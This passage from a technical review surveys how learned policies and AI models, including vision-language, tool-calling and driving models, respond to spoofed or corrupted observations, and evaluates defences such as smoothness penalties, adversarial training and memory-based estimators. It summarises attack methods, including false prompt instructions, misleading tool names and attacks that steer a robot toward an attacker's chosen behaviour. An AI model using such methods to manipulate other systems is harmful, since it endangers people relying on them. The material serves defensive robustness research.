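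Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's input includes the recent moves, so the altered record implies that KataGo itself had just played a pointless stone, which no opponent can force. The objection is strong for Go but matters less for sensors, because a spoofer aims to report events that did not happen. The experiment still tests only single moves, so it doesn't show how often a misled program would recover over a whole game.

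### Larger models

Comparing models of different sizes within one family avoids a problem in the camera attacks on robot arms, where the more robust models also had more cameras. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) attacked 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 832 questions about physical scenes such as traffic and robot arms. These models don't control anything, so the evidence comes from outside closed-loop control.

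The 12 attack methods include small pixel changes, images altered by a generative model, and false instructions in the prompt. The attacker prepares each case once, using substitute models, and never queries the target. Lou and colleagues count every wrong answer as an attack success, including answers that would have been wrong without an attack. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the average attack success rate fell only from 47.4% at 9 billion parameters to 45.4% at 122 billion. The table converts these averages into accuracy under attack.

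| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Success of false instructions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 68.9% | 52.6% | 16.3 | 63.7% |
| 27 billion | 71.2% | 54.8% | 16.4 | 66.0% |
| 122 billion | 72.8% | 54.6% | 18.2 | 64.3% |

The largest model is 3.9 points more accurate than the smallest on clean inputs but only 2.0 points more accurate under attack, so it loses more accuracy when attacked. Across all 13 models, those with higher clean accuracy tend to lose more points, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This is partly arithmetic, since a more accurate model has more points to lose.

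Lou and colleagues conclude that models with stronger clean performance are less vulnerable on average, but that scale does not make a model reliably robust. The first finding depends on counting every wrong answer under attack as a successful attack, including answers the model would have gotten wrong anyway. Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model with extra training in physical reasoning, had the highest average attack success rate of the 13 models, at 52.6%. It was also the least accurate without an attack and lost the fewest points under attack, 12.2, so its high rate mostly reflects weak clean performance.

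An attacker with access to the target models would probably do more damage than this study found. A patch attack designed for physical plausibility had almost no effect here, whereas the patches in the previous section made robot models fail almost every time when the attacker knew their parameters. But Lou and colleagues switched off the models' explicit reasoning, which might have helped. Judging by its full name, the largest model also uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, so the comparison understates what a fully active model of that size might do.

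Attackers can scale up too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) points out that many modern attacks succeed more often with more computation, so the outcome depends on how fast attack and defence each improve. It also reviews work in which image classifiers became more robust with more unlabelled training data and with deeper or wider networks. But studies that measured how robustness grows with the computation spent on adversarial training concluded that scale alone is not a full solution.

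### Typos and misleading labels

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 language models that choose which software tool to call and with what inputs. This too is outside closed-loop control of a machine, and each task consists of a single request. They compared four kinds of trouble:

- Typos and rewording in the request or the tool descriptions, which they class as corrupted observations.
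- An extra, wrong tool in the list, such as one with the same name as the right tool.
- Misleading information about a tool's cost or speed, such as a wrong tool whose name suggests that it is cheap.
- A first call that fails, for instance with a timeout, so that the model has to try again.

The table shows the accuracy lost to each one, in percentage points, for three families of models. Each loss has a margin of error of about 7 points.

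| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos and rewording | Extra tools | Misleading information | Failed first call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 67% | 2 | 17 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 75% | 2 | 10 | 37 | 38 |
| LoopTool, 8 billion | 71% | 5 | 17 | 43 | 30 |
| LoopTool, 32 billion | 78% | 3 | 12 | 51 | 40 |
| MUA-RL, 8 billion | 68% | 2 | 16 | 40 | 23 |
| MUA-RL, 32 billion | 68% | 3 | −1 | 40 | 22 |

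The small losses from typos are weak evidence that language models resist false observations, because a typo is closer to random noise than to an attack. A misleading tool name is closer to spoofing, because it is plausible but false and the model reads it in the same text as everything else. In many of these cases, the tool's description gave its true, higher cost, but the models often relied on the name. Larger models were not reliably better at spotting the contradiction. The loss from extra tools did fall with size in all three model families, although only the change in MUA-RL clearly exceeds the margin of error.

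Changing the training data had a clearer effect on the loss from misleading information than increasing model size did. Zhou and colleagues retrained a 3-billion-parameter model on corrupted examples, which cut that loss from 45 to 33 points with almost no change in clean accuracy. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters lowered the loss by 4 points in one model family, raised it by 8 in another and left it unchanged in the third. The retraining did not reduce the loss from extra tools.

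### Reasoning in a driving model

A model that reasons before it acts might be able to detect a bad observation. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested this idea on Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA with 10 billion parameters. The model uses camera images and the car's recent motion to predict the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points. It also writes a short reason for its plan, such as that the vehicle ahead is braking.

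Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first with clean images and then with eight corruptions: four levels of noise, darkening, brightening, and light and heavy fog. The corruptions imitate natural faults rather than a deliberate attack.

The average distance between the predicted and the actual path was 2.00 metres with clean images and 2.01 to 2.30 metres with corrupted ones. The model's stated reasons changed far more, differing in 17% of clips under light fog and in 53% under the heaviest noise. In one typical failure, its explanation changed from keeping its distance to the vehicle ahead to continuing in its lane because nothing needed attention. The explanations expressed no more doubt about corrupted images than about clean ones, so they gave no sign that the model had detected the fault.

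In the paper, the predicted path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures combine the shifts at all 64 points into one length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical shift per point of about 2.7 metres when the reason changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. Changed reasons and changed paths are linked, but a car can't use this link directly as an alarm because the comparison also needs the clean image.

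To test whether reasoning improved the path, Priyadershi and Frtunikj also limited the model to a single token of text, which removed the explanation. The average error over all conditions rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, so the model was 11.8% more accurate with reasoning. But reasoning hardly changed how much accuracy the model lost to noise. Its advantage was 0.30 metres both with clean images and under the heaviest noise, which added 0.22 metres to the error with or without reasoning. A line fitted through the four noise levels has a slope about 15% lower with reasoning, which amounts to less than 0.05 metres over the whole range.

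The data do not support another suggestion in *Lost in Fog*, that the model is most brittle where it performs best. The paper's example is vehicle following, which it reports as having the lowest clean error, 1.75 metres, and an increase of 0.34 metres under heavy noise. However, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, list lower clean errors for lane keeping (1.31 metres) and passing (1.54 metres). Under heavy noise, the error in passing rose by only 0.14 metres.

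The path may have changed so little in large part because the data on the car's own position and motion stayed accurate. The corruptions affected only the camera pixels, whereas a GPS spoofer would falsify that data. The test was also open-loop, so the car never moved according to a bad prediction and errors could not build up.

Letting a model examine the image more closely does not reliably help either. Lou and colleagues gave eight of their models a tool for zooming into and rotating parts of an image. Depending on the model, the average success of visual attacks fell by up to 5.7 points or rose by up to 5.0. The tool works on the same altered image, so it can magnify false details as easily as real ones.

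### How much capability helps

Most of these results show that capability improves performance under attack, but slowly. The Qwen3.5 models' accuracy under attack rose by 2 points between 9 and 122 billion parameters, with no gain between 27 and 122 billion. At the overall rate, recovering the 18 points that the largest model loses under attack would take nine more size increases of the same proportion. There is even weaker evidence that more capable models lose less performance when attacked. The loss grew with model size in *REDPHYS*, grew in some cases and shrank in others in *AgentRobustBench*, and barely changed with reasoning in the driving model.

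None of the systems became robust through capability alone. KataGo is the clearest example. It had far more skill than any person, an opponent to train against and a very large amount of search, yet it lost most of its games to an adversary that amateurs can beat. None of these experiments spoofed a sensor in a working control loop, so they don't show how large the effect would be there, but they are reason not to assume that a better policy will be robust. Changing what a system trained on reduced some losses that greater size did not, as when Zhou and colleagues added corrupted examples. Control researchers have tried the same approach on policies that fly, walk and drive.

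## Training a policy on corrupted observations

Ordinary training does not measure how a policy responds to false readings, so the simplest remedy is to include that response in the training objective. Researchers have done this in four main ways: penalizing changes in action, training an attacker alongside the policy, using a pessimistic estimate of future reward, and adding deliberate noise that supports a mathematical guarantee.

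### Penalising changes in action

The smoothness penalty from the earlier experiments is an extra term in the training loss. With J(π) as the expected clean return and B(s) again as the set of states an attacker may report, training minimises:

loss = −J(π) + λ · Σₛ max over s′ in B(s) of D(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s′))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The designer sets λ, the weight of the penalty. Finding the exact maximum for a neural network is slow, so implementations usually calculate an upper bound instead.

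Suppose the hovering drone's policy draws a velocity command from a normal distribution with mean −k times the reported position and standard deviation 0.5, and the attacker can shift the reported position by up to 0.3 metres. For two normal distributions with equal variance, D is the squared difference between the means divided by twice the variance. With k = 0.8, the means differ by up to 0.24, so D is 0.115. With k = 0.2, they differ by up to 0.06, so D is 0.007, one-sixteenth as much. The penalty therefore favours the slower controller, even though it is worse at correcting real errors and, as before, ends up just as far off target under a constant bias.

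*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) compared an ordinary policy with a smoothed one on three simulated robots. The attacked return is each policy's own return under the most damaging attack tested.

| Robot | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,720 | 850 | 4,268 | 3,318 |
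| HalfCheetah | 3,680 | 160 | 2,963 | 2,826 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 820 | 3,198 | 1,579 |

The smoothing penalty reduced return on clean observations by 3% on Hopper, 10% on Ant and 19% on HalfCheetah. In two simple mazes it caused no measurable reduction, and the smoothed policy kept more than three-quarters of its return under attack. The size of the reduction seems to depend on how much the task needs sharp reactions.

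### Training against an attacker that also learns

Alternating training freezes the policy while an attacker learns to degrade its performance, then freezes the attacker while the policy learns to withstand the attacks, and repeats. Unlike a smoothness penalty, this trains the policy against attacks that unfold over many steps.

A policy can overfit to the attacker it trains against. If the attacker always shifts the drone's reported position 2 metres north, the policy can learn to subtract 2 metres. It will then hover on target under that attack, 2 metres off target with uncorrupted sensors, and 4 metres off if the attacker switches to a southward shift. The next round of training may only replace this error with the opposite one.

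In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in a simulation of two wind turbines, one behind the other. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind moves its wake off the rear one, which can raise their total power. The controller chooses the turbines' angles from current and recent readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. The attacker could shift the wind speed reading by up to 4 metres per second, when the true speed was only 6 to 7, and the direction reading by up to 10 degrees. Each error could change by at most a tenth of its limit per step, so the false readings drifted instead of jumping.

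Controllers trained against attackers on three schedules. In the first, an "arms race", each new controller trained only against the latest attacker. In the second, it trained against attackers chosen at random from all earlier ones. In the third, controller and attacker learned at the same time. For comparison, another controller trained on random noise plus a constant bias.

The best arms-race controller produced at least 7.9% more power than turbines that face the wind, against every selected attacker. The controller trained on noise lost 39% in its worst case. One attacker sent false signals, including a zero reading for the rear turbine's power, and the noise-trained controller responded with angles that would probably break a real turbine.

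The loss of performance on uncorrupted observations varied from round to round. Some arms-race controllers did badly on these observations, and later ones did well again. Controllers trained against the whole pool of earlier attackers did better on them in most rounds, but their performance also dropped late in training. Quick and colleagues warn that results differ greatly between random seeds, so their ranking of the three schedules may not hold up.

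The study also included a conventional controller that calculates turbine angles from a wind model. It was designed so that false readings could cancel its gain over simply facing the turbines into the wind, but could not make it perform worse than that. This limit required no adversarial training, but it assumed that the turbines could still orient themselves by the true wind direction.

### Learning worst-case values

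An attacker is expensive to train, and a weak one teaches the policy little. WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) instead estimates how badly an attack could turn out. Let A(s′) be the set of actions that some allowed false reading could make the policy choose in the next state, s′. The worst-case value of action a in state s is then:

W(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of W(s′, a′)

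An ordinary value estimate uses the action the policy would choose at s′ without an attack, while W uses the most harmful action an attacker could induce there. We omit the average over possible next states here for simplicity.

Suppose a drone can fly through a narrow alley, worth 100 points when its sensors are accurate, or along a wide street, worth 90. A small false reading could steer it into a wall in the alley, for a worst-case value of −50, but could cause only a detour in the street, for a worst-case value of 70. A policy trained the ordinary way takes the alley. If the designer instead trains it on the average of the normal and worst-case values, the alley scores 25 and the street 80, so the policy learns to avoid places where a small error would be disastrous, even though it earns 10 points less when nobody attacks.

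WocaR-RL also adds a smoothness penalty, concentrated on states where a wrong action would do the most harm. On the robot-arm tasks described below, it lowered the clean return by about a quarter.

### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Randomised smoothing, unlike the methods described so far, gives a firm guarantee about a trained network. The designer adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every component of every observation, both in testing and in use. An attacker's small shift is then hard to distinguish from the noise, which limits how much the shift can change the outcome.

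If the noisy policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, its success probability under attack is at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and ε is the size of the whole attack, meaning the square root of the sum of squared changes over all components and all steps. With p = 0.95, the guaranteed success rate is 87% when ε is half of σ, 74% when ε equals σ, and 36% when ε is twice σ.

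The guarantee applies to the policy with added noise, in the environment where the designer measured p, which requires repeated trials. It covers every attack of size ε, but it is weak against persistent spoofing because ε grows with the attack's duration. A 10-centimetre GPS bias that lasts 100 steps has an ε of 1 metre, so a 74% guarantee requires 1 metre of added noise. A 5-metre bias over the same period has an ε of 50 metres and requires 50 metres of noise. Few drones could reach a target with readings that noisy, so p would fall sharply even without an attack.

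### Attackers with a goal of their own

Most of these defences assume that an attacker wants the policy to fail. Yamabe et al. study attackers who want it to do something specific. For example, an attacker might make a self-driving car slow down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion, or steer it toward a particular shop, while barely reducing its reward.

The attacker needs a few recordings of the behaviour it is trying to induce. It trains one network to distinguish these recordings from the victim's behaviour under attack, and another to find false observations that make the two hard to distinguish. Like the earlier learned adversary, the attacker doesn't need the victim's parameters. One version uses the victim's observations and actions, and another uses only the observations.

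The tests used ten simulated robot-arm tasks in opposing pairs, such as opening and closing a window. The attacker tried to make an arm trained for one task perform its opposite, with ε = 0.3 on a normalised scale. Averaged over the ten tasks, the attack succeeded in 58% of trials with access to the victim's actions and 55% without it. Random noise succeeded in 2%. An attack that had full access to the policy but chose each false reading separately succeeded in only 11%, because it didn't plan ahead. The main attack's success rate ranged from 100% on three tasks to zero on one, where the arm had learned to close a drawer and the attacker wanted it open. Twenty recordings were enough, and four worked almost as well. The attack was much weaker when the observations were camera images.

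#### Why early sensitivity matters most

A defender can't train against an attacker's goal without knowing it. Yamabe and colleagues therefore derive a limit on the attacker's gain that holds for any goal:

(attacker's gain)² ≤ constant × Σₜ γᵗ · E[Dₜ]

The gain is how much the false observations increase the reward, as the attacker measures it. Dₜ is the divergence at step t between the actions the policy would choose with genuine and false observations. If Dₜ is small at every step, no attacker can gain much, whatever their goal.

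With γ = 0.99, the weight γᵗ falls from 1 at the first step to 0.37 at step 100 and 0.05 at step 300. An early wrong action changes every state that follows, while a late one affects only the few steps left, whose rewards are heavily discounted. Late attacks can still do harm, because a drone's last few steps before landing may matter more than all the others, and a discounted sum can understate their importance.

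The defence, time-discounted robust training, multiplies the smoothness penalty at step t by γᵗ. The policy learns to react cautiously early on and more freely later, which should preserve more of its performance on uncorrupted observations. The table shows averages over the ten tasks. The attacker's return is the victim's score on the attacker's chosen task under the most successful of six attacks, so a lower return is safer.

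| Training method | Clean return | Attacker's return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,545 | 3,234 |
| Alternating training | 4,543 | 2,860 |
| Alternating training with the PA-AD attacker | 4,082 | 2,501 |
| Minimising the drop in return under attack | 4,312 | 2,349 |
| Worst-case values (WocaR) | 3,467 | 1,687 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,510 | 765 |
| Time-discounted smoothness penalty | 4,244 | 1,500 |

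Basic alternating training barely lowered the clean return but gave little protection. Its training attacker tried to lower the policy's reward, so the policy was never trained against an attacker with another aim. The smoothness penalty, which doesn't depend on the attacker's aim, gave the most protection but lowered the clean return by 23%. Time-discounting reduced that loss to 7%.

Yamabe and colleagues report that time-discounting the penalty improved clean return by an average of 28.2% per task over the uniform penalty, with comparable robustness. However, robustness was comparable on only eight of the ten tasks. In one of the other two, the attacker tried to make an arm trained to open a drawer close it instead. The attacker's return was 4 with the uniform penalty and 4,860 with the time-discounted one, slightly higher than with no defence. In the other, the summary lists 1,928 as the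 attacker's highest return, but the detailed results include an attack that reached 4,067. Without these two tasks, the average improvement in clean return is 18.9%.

The drawer task also contributed the largest single improvement in clean return, 96.5%. The uniformly smoothed arm was poor at opening drawers even without an attack, so some of its robustness may have come from responding less to all inputs. On the three simulated robots in the first table, the time-discounted version did better, losing less than 3% of the ordinary clean return on each, with attacked returns close to those of the uniform penalty.

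### From computed perturbations to GPS spoofing

Defenders usually train a policy on attacks that are easy to compute, but a real attacker can use any attack the sensor allows. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* tests whether robustness to the first kind of attack carries over to the second. In the simulation, a drone must reach a target while avoiding moving obstacles, and it observes their positions relative to its own GPS position.

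Training has two stages. In the first, an adversary controls 10% of each action, which makes the policy more cautious. In the second, the policy trains on observations with gradient-based changes that grow over 13 levels. At each level, training is designed to preserve the distribution of the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the critic's estimate of future reward and a new estimate made one step later. The idea is that different attacks may corrupt observations in different ways but disturb these value estimates similarly.

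The test attacks used spoofed GPS positions, which the policy had not seen in training. When the spoofed positions had a constant offset, the policy reached the target within 500 steps in about 99–100% of missions, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. Several of those methods did worse than a policy with no robust training, because resistance to one kind of attack had left them more vulnerable to another.

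A second attack shifted the drone's apparent position away from the nearest obstacle, so the obstacle seemed farther away than it was. The shift grew gradually to imitate a spoofer avoiding detection. Most policies still reached the target, but the new method needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative.

This is the most direct evidence so far that training on computed perturbations can help against spoofing, but it has limits. A flight counted as a success if the drone arrived in time, even if it came too close to an obstacle on the way. The researchers chose among three versions of the policy by comparing conflicts with obstacles under spoofing, so the spoofing tests influenced the final choice, though not the training. They left tests on independently trained copies to future work.

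The result also doesn't mean that the policy detected the false position. A constant GPS offset shifts the target and all the obstacles equally, so nothing in a single observation reveals it. In the study's follow-up tests, the offset was only 0.05 units on a route about 13 units long, so a policy can succeed by flying steadily to a point very near the target.

The study proves an upper bound on how much return a policy loses under an unfamiliar attack. The bound is tight only if the attack changes the temporal-difference errors about as much as the last training level did. A designer can check this condition for a known attack but not for one that nobody has tried.

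### Resistance to lighting at the expense of colour

Corrupting an input during training can also teach a policy to ignore it. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) reports this effect in vision-language-action models (VLAs) that control a robot arm. The attacker shines a fixed coloured spotlight on the workspace. In simulation, the most effective spotlight settings reduced the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA, from 58–89% to zero in all three groups of tasks.

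They then trained SmolVLA on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Its simulated success rate under the spotlight returned to about its normal level, and its success on clean images hardly changed. By the usual measures, the defence seemed to have almost no downside.

A greyscale test suggested that the defended model had stopped using colour. Without colour, the original model failed nearly every task, while the defended one did about as well as before, with 90.5% success in one group. The loss hadn't shown up in the clean success rate because the standard tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart objects that differ only in colour.

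Watanabe and colleagues used a real robot arm to compare a task in which colour didn't matter with one in which the robot had to pick the red or the blue ball as instructed. The table shows SmolVLA's success rates, from 40 trials per condition for the first task and 80 for the second.

| Training images | Colour irrelevant, normal light | Colour irrelevant, spotlight | Colour needed, normal light | Colour needed, spotlight |
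|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All properties varied | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| All except hue varied | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

When training varied every property, the robot chose the right ball about as often as it would have by chance, and 90% of its failures in normal light came from picking the wrong colour. Keeping the hue fixed during training avoided this problem without weakening the defence, so the drop in accuracy came from the choice of corruption and was not inherent to robustness.

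Results from the larger model, π0.5, don't confirm the loss of colour skill. Its success on the colour task in normal light was 47.5% with unaltered images and 40.0% with every property varied, a difference well within the margin of error. It often picked the wrong ball even before the defence, so it had little colour skill to lose.

The same could happen with GPS. A policy trained with large random position errors may learn to navigate by camera alone. That would protect it from GPS spoofing, but it could get lost in fog, where GPS is the better sensor. Tests in clear weather would not show the problem.

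### Testing a defence against a new attacker

A defence changes the policy, so an attack designed for the old policy may no longer be the most harmful one. A fair test requires training new attackers against the finished policy and giving them access to any filtering or added noise that the defence uses. In the turbine study's arms race, attackers trained against the current controller usually beat it. The 7.9% gain comes from a separate comparison against a few selected attackers, so it does not put an upper bound on the harm a new attacker could do to that controller. Tseng and colleagues' Go programs also resisted familiar adversaries but lost to new ones.

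A new attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Yamabe and colleagues noticed that their imitation attacker can fail to train against a very robust policy because it never gets close enough to the desired behaviour to learn from it. Attackers trained on a numerical reward still had a reward to improve.

The drawer-opening arm shows how easily a failed attack could mislead a tester. The table gives the attacker's return under five attacks.

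| Attack | No defence | Time-discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1,069 | 1,143 |
| Each step chosen separately | 2,891 | 667 |
| PA-AD | 3,768 | 1,498 |
| Learned from the attacker's reward | 4,658 | 4,770 |
| Learned from recordings | 4,760 | 4,860 |

The last two attacks show that the defence gave no protection on this task, but a tester who used only the first three would conclude that it had cut the worst case by more than half. At a minimum, testers therefore need to run several different attack methods, each with more than one random seed, and report the worst result.

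By this standard, the evidence on GPS and lighting is incomplete. The GPS attacks followed fixed rules and did not adapt to the policy's responses, so a spoofer who optimised the drift against that drone might do more damage within the same limits. Watanabe and colleagues likewise kept the spotlight constant throughout each trial instead of changing it as the robot moved.

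## Giving the policy memory and attack-aware state estimates

If a policy receives only the current observation, training cannot teach it to recognise a GPS position that is false but plausible. A sequence of observations can reveal more. Suppose a drone flies north at 2 metres per second and gets one reading per second. From the third second on, a spoofer adds 5 metres to the drone's GPS position. The speed reading comes from another sensor and stays accurate.

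| Time | GPS position | Measured speed | Change in GPS position | Start plus distance flown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 2 m/s | – | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 2 m | 2 m/s | 2 m | 2 m | 0 m |
| 2 s | 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m | 4 m | 0 m |
| 3 s | 11 m | 2 m/s | 7 m | 6 m | 5 m |
| 4 s | 13 m | 2 m/s | 2 m | 8 m | 5 m |
| 5 s | 15 m | 2 m/s | 2 m | 10 m | 5 m |

The observation at 3 seconds looks normal on its own, since an unspoofed drone would report the same position and speed two and a half seconds later. Compared with the previous observation, though, it implies that the drone covered 7 metres in one second at a reported speed of 2 metres per second.

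By the fourth second, successive readings agree again. A policy that compares only the last two readings would detect a fault once and then use the false position. To stay on course, it has to carry its own estimate forward, as in the fifth column.

A slow drift is harder to detect. Suppose the false position drifts by 0.1 metres per second and the speed sensor's reading each second has an independent random error of 0.3 metres per second. After N seconds, the GPS position is off by 0.1N metres, while the typical error in the distance calculated from the speed sensor is 0.3√N metres. The drift takes 81 seconds to reach three times that error, and by then the GPS position is 8.1 metres off.

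A gap also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. To identify it, the policy needs further information, such as the fact that a drone can't speed up to 7 metres per second and slow down again within a second, or that attacks on GPS are more common than faults in the speed sensor. An attacker who also falsifies the speed can remove the gap, as the next section discusses.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that, against an attacker whose strategy is fixed, the policy faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best action can depend on the whole history. For the grid with traps described earlier, they computed a policy with eight memory states that reached the goal almost as reliably as if there were no attack. But the computation used the attacker's exact strategy, which a real defender wouldn't know, and such exact methods work only for small problems.

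### A teacher that knows about the attack

ARMOR, a drone controller that Dash and colleagues prepared for the 2026 robotics conference ICRA, uses a network trained in two stages to infer from past sensor readings what an attacker is doing.

In the first, a "teacher" encoder receives the drone's reported position, speed, orientation and rotation rates, along with the simulator's record of the attack. The record lists the spoofed sensor, the affected readings, the size of the bias and its duration. For example, it might say that the GPS position is off by −5 metres along one axis for 10 time steps. The encoder compresses all this into a latent state, a list of 20 numbers that summarises the situation, with a variance that expresses uncertainty. Its loss has three terms:

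teacher loss = reconstruction error + KL term + attack-classification error

The reconstruction error is large when a second network can't recover the encoder's inputs from the latent state, so this term makes the encoder keep the important information. The KL term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section to keep the latent states close to a simple reference distribution, so that similar situations get similar latent states. The last term penalises the encoder for misidentifying the type of attack.

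The drone's true position can be worked out from a latent state that contains both the false reading and its bias, even though none of these terms requires the model to predict that position. The policy receives only the latent state, not the raw readings, and learns to use it through reinforcement learning.

A real drone has no record of the attack, so the second stage trains a "student" encoder that sees only the previous 200 observations. The student is a recurrent network (an LSTM), which reads them in order and updates an internal memory. Training minimises this loss:

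student loss = ‖l − l̄‖² + ‖a(l) − a(l̄)‖² + attack-classification error

Here l is the student's latent state, l̄ is the teacher's, and a(·) is the action the policy would take. The first term trains the student to reproduce the teacher's latent state. The second penalises differences in the resulting action, because a small error in the latent state may change the action a lot or not at all. The third trains the student to identify the attack from the history alone. The policy doesn't change in this stage. Only the policy and the student go on the drone.

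The student can't recover information that isn't in its history. If a constant 5-metre offset began more than 200 steps ago, every position in the student's window has the same error and the jump is no longer visible. The window might then fit two true positions, 5 metres apart, equally well. A network trained on squared error tends to output the average of the possible answers, which here would be 2.5 metres from each.

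### ARMOR's results

Dash and colleagues tested ARMOR only in a physics simulator, on one model of quadcopter. They compared it with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy alongside an adversary, and the hybrid recovery policy (HRP), which uses a learned policy in unsafe zones and a conventional stabilising controller elsewhere. The table shows the share of successful missions, with the share of crashes in brackets.

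| Spoofed sensor | False signal | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Drift of 1–20 m | 40% (50%) | 82% (0%) | 87% (0%) |
| Gyroscope | Oscillation of 1–90° | 32% (60%) | 78% (0%) | 83% (0%) |
| Accelerometer | Oscillation of 0.5–1 m/s² | 30% (50%) | 80% (0%) | 83% (0%) |
| Magnetometer | Random error of 10–90° | 62% (15%) | 92% (0%) | 94% (0%) |
| Optical flow | Random error of 0.1–0.5 m/s | 46% (30%) | 83% (0%) | 90% (0%) |

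The paper gives ARMOR's average success as 88%, although the five figures average 87.4%. RARL averages 83% and also had no crashes, so ARMOR's advantage on these attacks is small. Without attacks, ARMOR and a policy with no encoder both reached a reward of about 2,200, so ARMOR's robustness did not visibly reduce its clean performance.

A mission counted as a success if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal, so a drone that followed a 3-metre GPS bias all the way would pass if it didn't crash. ARMOR seems to have done much better, drifting only 0.1 metres on average during GPS attacks. But 13% of those missions failed without a crash, so the average drift must not capture everything that went wrong.

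ARMOR's advantage was larger against stealthy GPS attacks, whose bias grew steadily or in small steps. It succeeded in 80.7% of missions and never crashed, while RARL succeeded in 63.2% and crashed in 18.4%. Dash and colleagues credit the student's history, which lets it detect gradual trends. ARMOR's average drift still rose to 3.2 metres. This fits the calculation above, in which a slow bias becomes large before it can be distinguished from noise.

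They also trained each method on attacks against a single sensor and tested it on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | RARL success | RARL crashes | ARMOR success | ARMOR crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% | 80% | 55% | 8% |

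These are ARMOR's most impressive results, because a defender rarely knows which sensor an attacker will choose. They suggest that the student learned something more general than how to subtract a GPS bias. Still, the drone failed in 30% to 50% of these missions, and it crashed in three of the four tests.

The ARMOR policy with the teacher also learned faster, reaching a reward of 2,100 under attack in fewer than 600,000 simulated time steps, compared with nearly 1.2 million for RARL. Time steps are only a rough measure of training computation, however, since ARMOR also has to train two encoders.

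RARL may have been a weak baseline because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, its original adversary acts on the environment to prepare a policy for changes in mass or friction, and doesn't falsify observations. A recurrent policy trained against a learned observation attacker would have been a closer comparison. ARMOR's attacks also followed preset patterns, and no attacker searched for a bias that would fool the student specifically.

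The experiments can't show how much of the benefit comes from memory. The policy with no encoder crashed in every mission under GPS and gyroscope attacks, but it lacked ARMOR's memory, latent state and information about attacks. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test a student that receives only one observation, and a recurrent policy trained without spoofed sensors.

### Memory when sensors go silent

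In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of memory more directly, though with missing readings rather than false ones. They used PPO to train policies for four simulated robots. Some policies received only the current observation. Others had a recurrent network or a state-space model, both of which keep a running summary of the past. A third group used transformers, which can access individual past observations.

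Each sensor could fail on its own or together with its group, for instance because the group shares a power line. Under the paper's settings, a given sensor worked about 61% of the time. For each failed sensor, the policy received a zero and a marker showing that the reading was missing.

With all sensors working, the policy without memory often earned the highest return, because one observation of these robots contains nearly everything the policy needs. When sensors failed, the standard transformer did best. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues think this is because it can ignore missing readings and use whichever past ones are available. But memory did not guarantee good results, even when the policy trained under the same failures. One transformer variant, UniTS, did poorly in every setting. The researchers suspect that it had more trouble learning how the variables move together because it processes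 each one separately.

The outages in this experiment were very short, although the paper's title refers to sensor drift and its text describes the failures as persistent. A failed group had a 90% chance of recovering at each step, so outages lasted 1.1 steps on average. A policy could bridge most of them by remembering one or two earlier readings, but that would be little help against a GPS attack that lasts a minute.

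The study also proves a bound on the return that a policy loses to such failures:

expected loss ≤ [L_Q · L_π / (1 − γ)] · Σᵢ dᵢhᵢ

- L_π measures how strongly the policy's actions respond to a change in the observation.
- L_Q measures how strongly the expected return responds to a change in the action.
- dᵢ is the share of time that sensor i is down, and hᵢ is the average size of its reading.
- γ is the discount factor.

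If the policy reacts half as strongly to its observations, the bound halves. Like the earlier bound for false observations, this one depends on the policy's smoothness but not on its clean return.

A second part of the theorem limits how far the loss in a single run can exceed this average. That limit grows with the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the state of the robot and its sensors depends little on how they started. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and 95% confidence, the limit reaches its maximum at a mixing time of about nine steps. Beyond that, it rules nothing out, because it allows the largest possible loss at every step.

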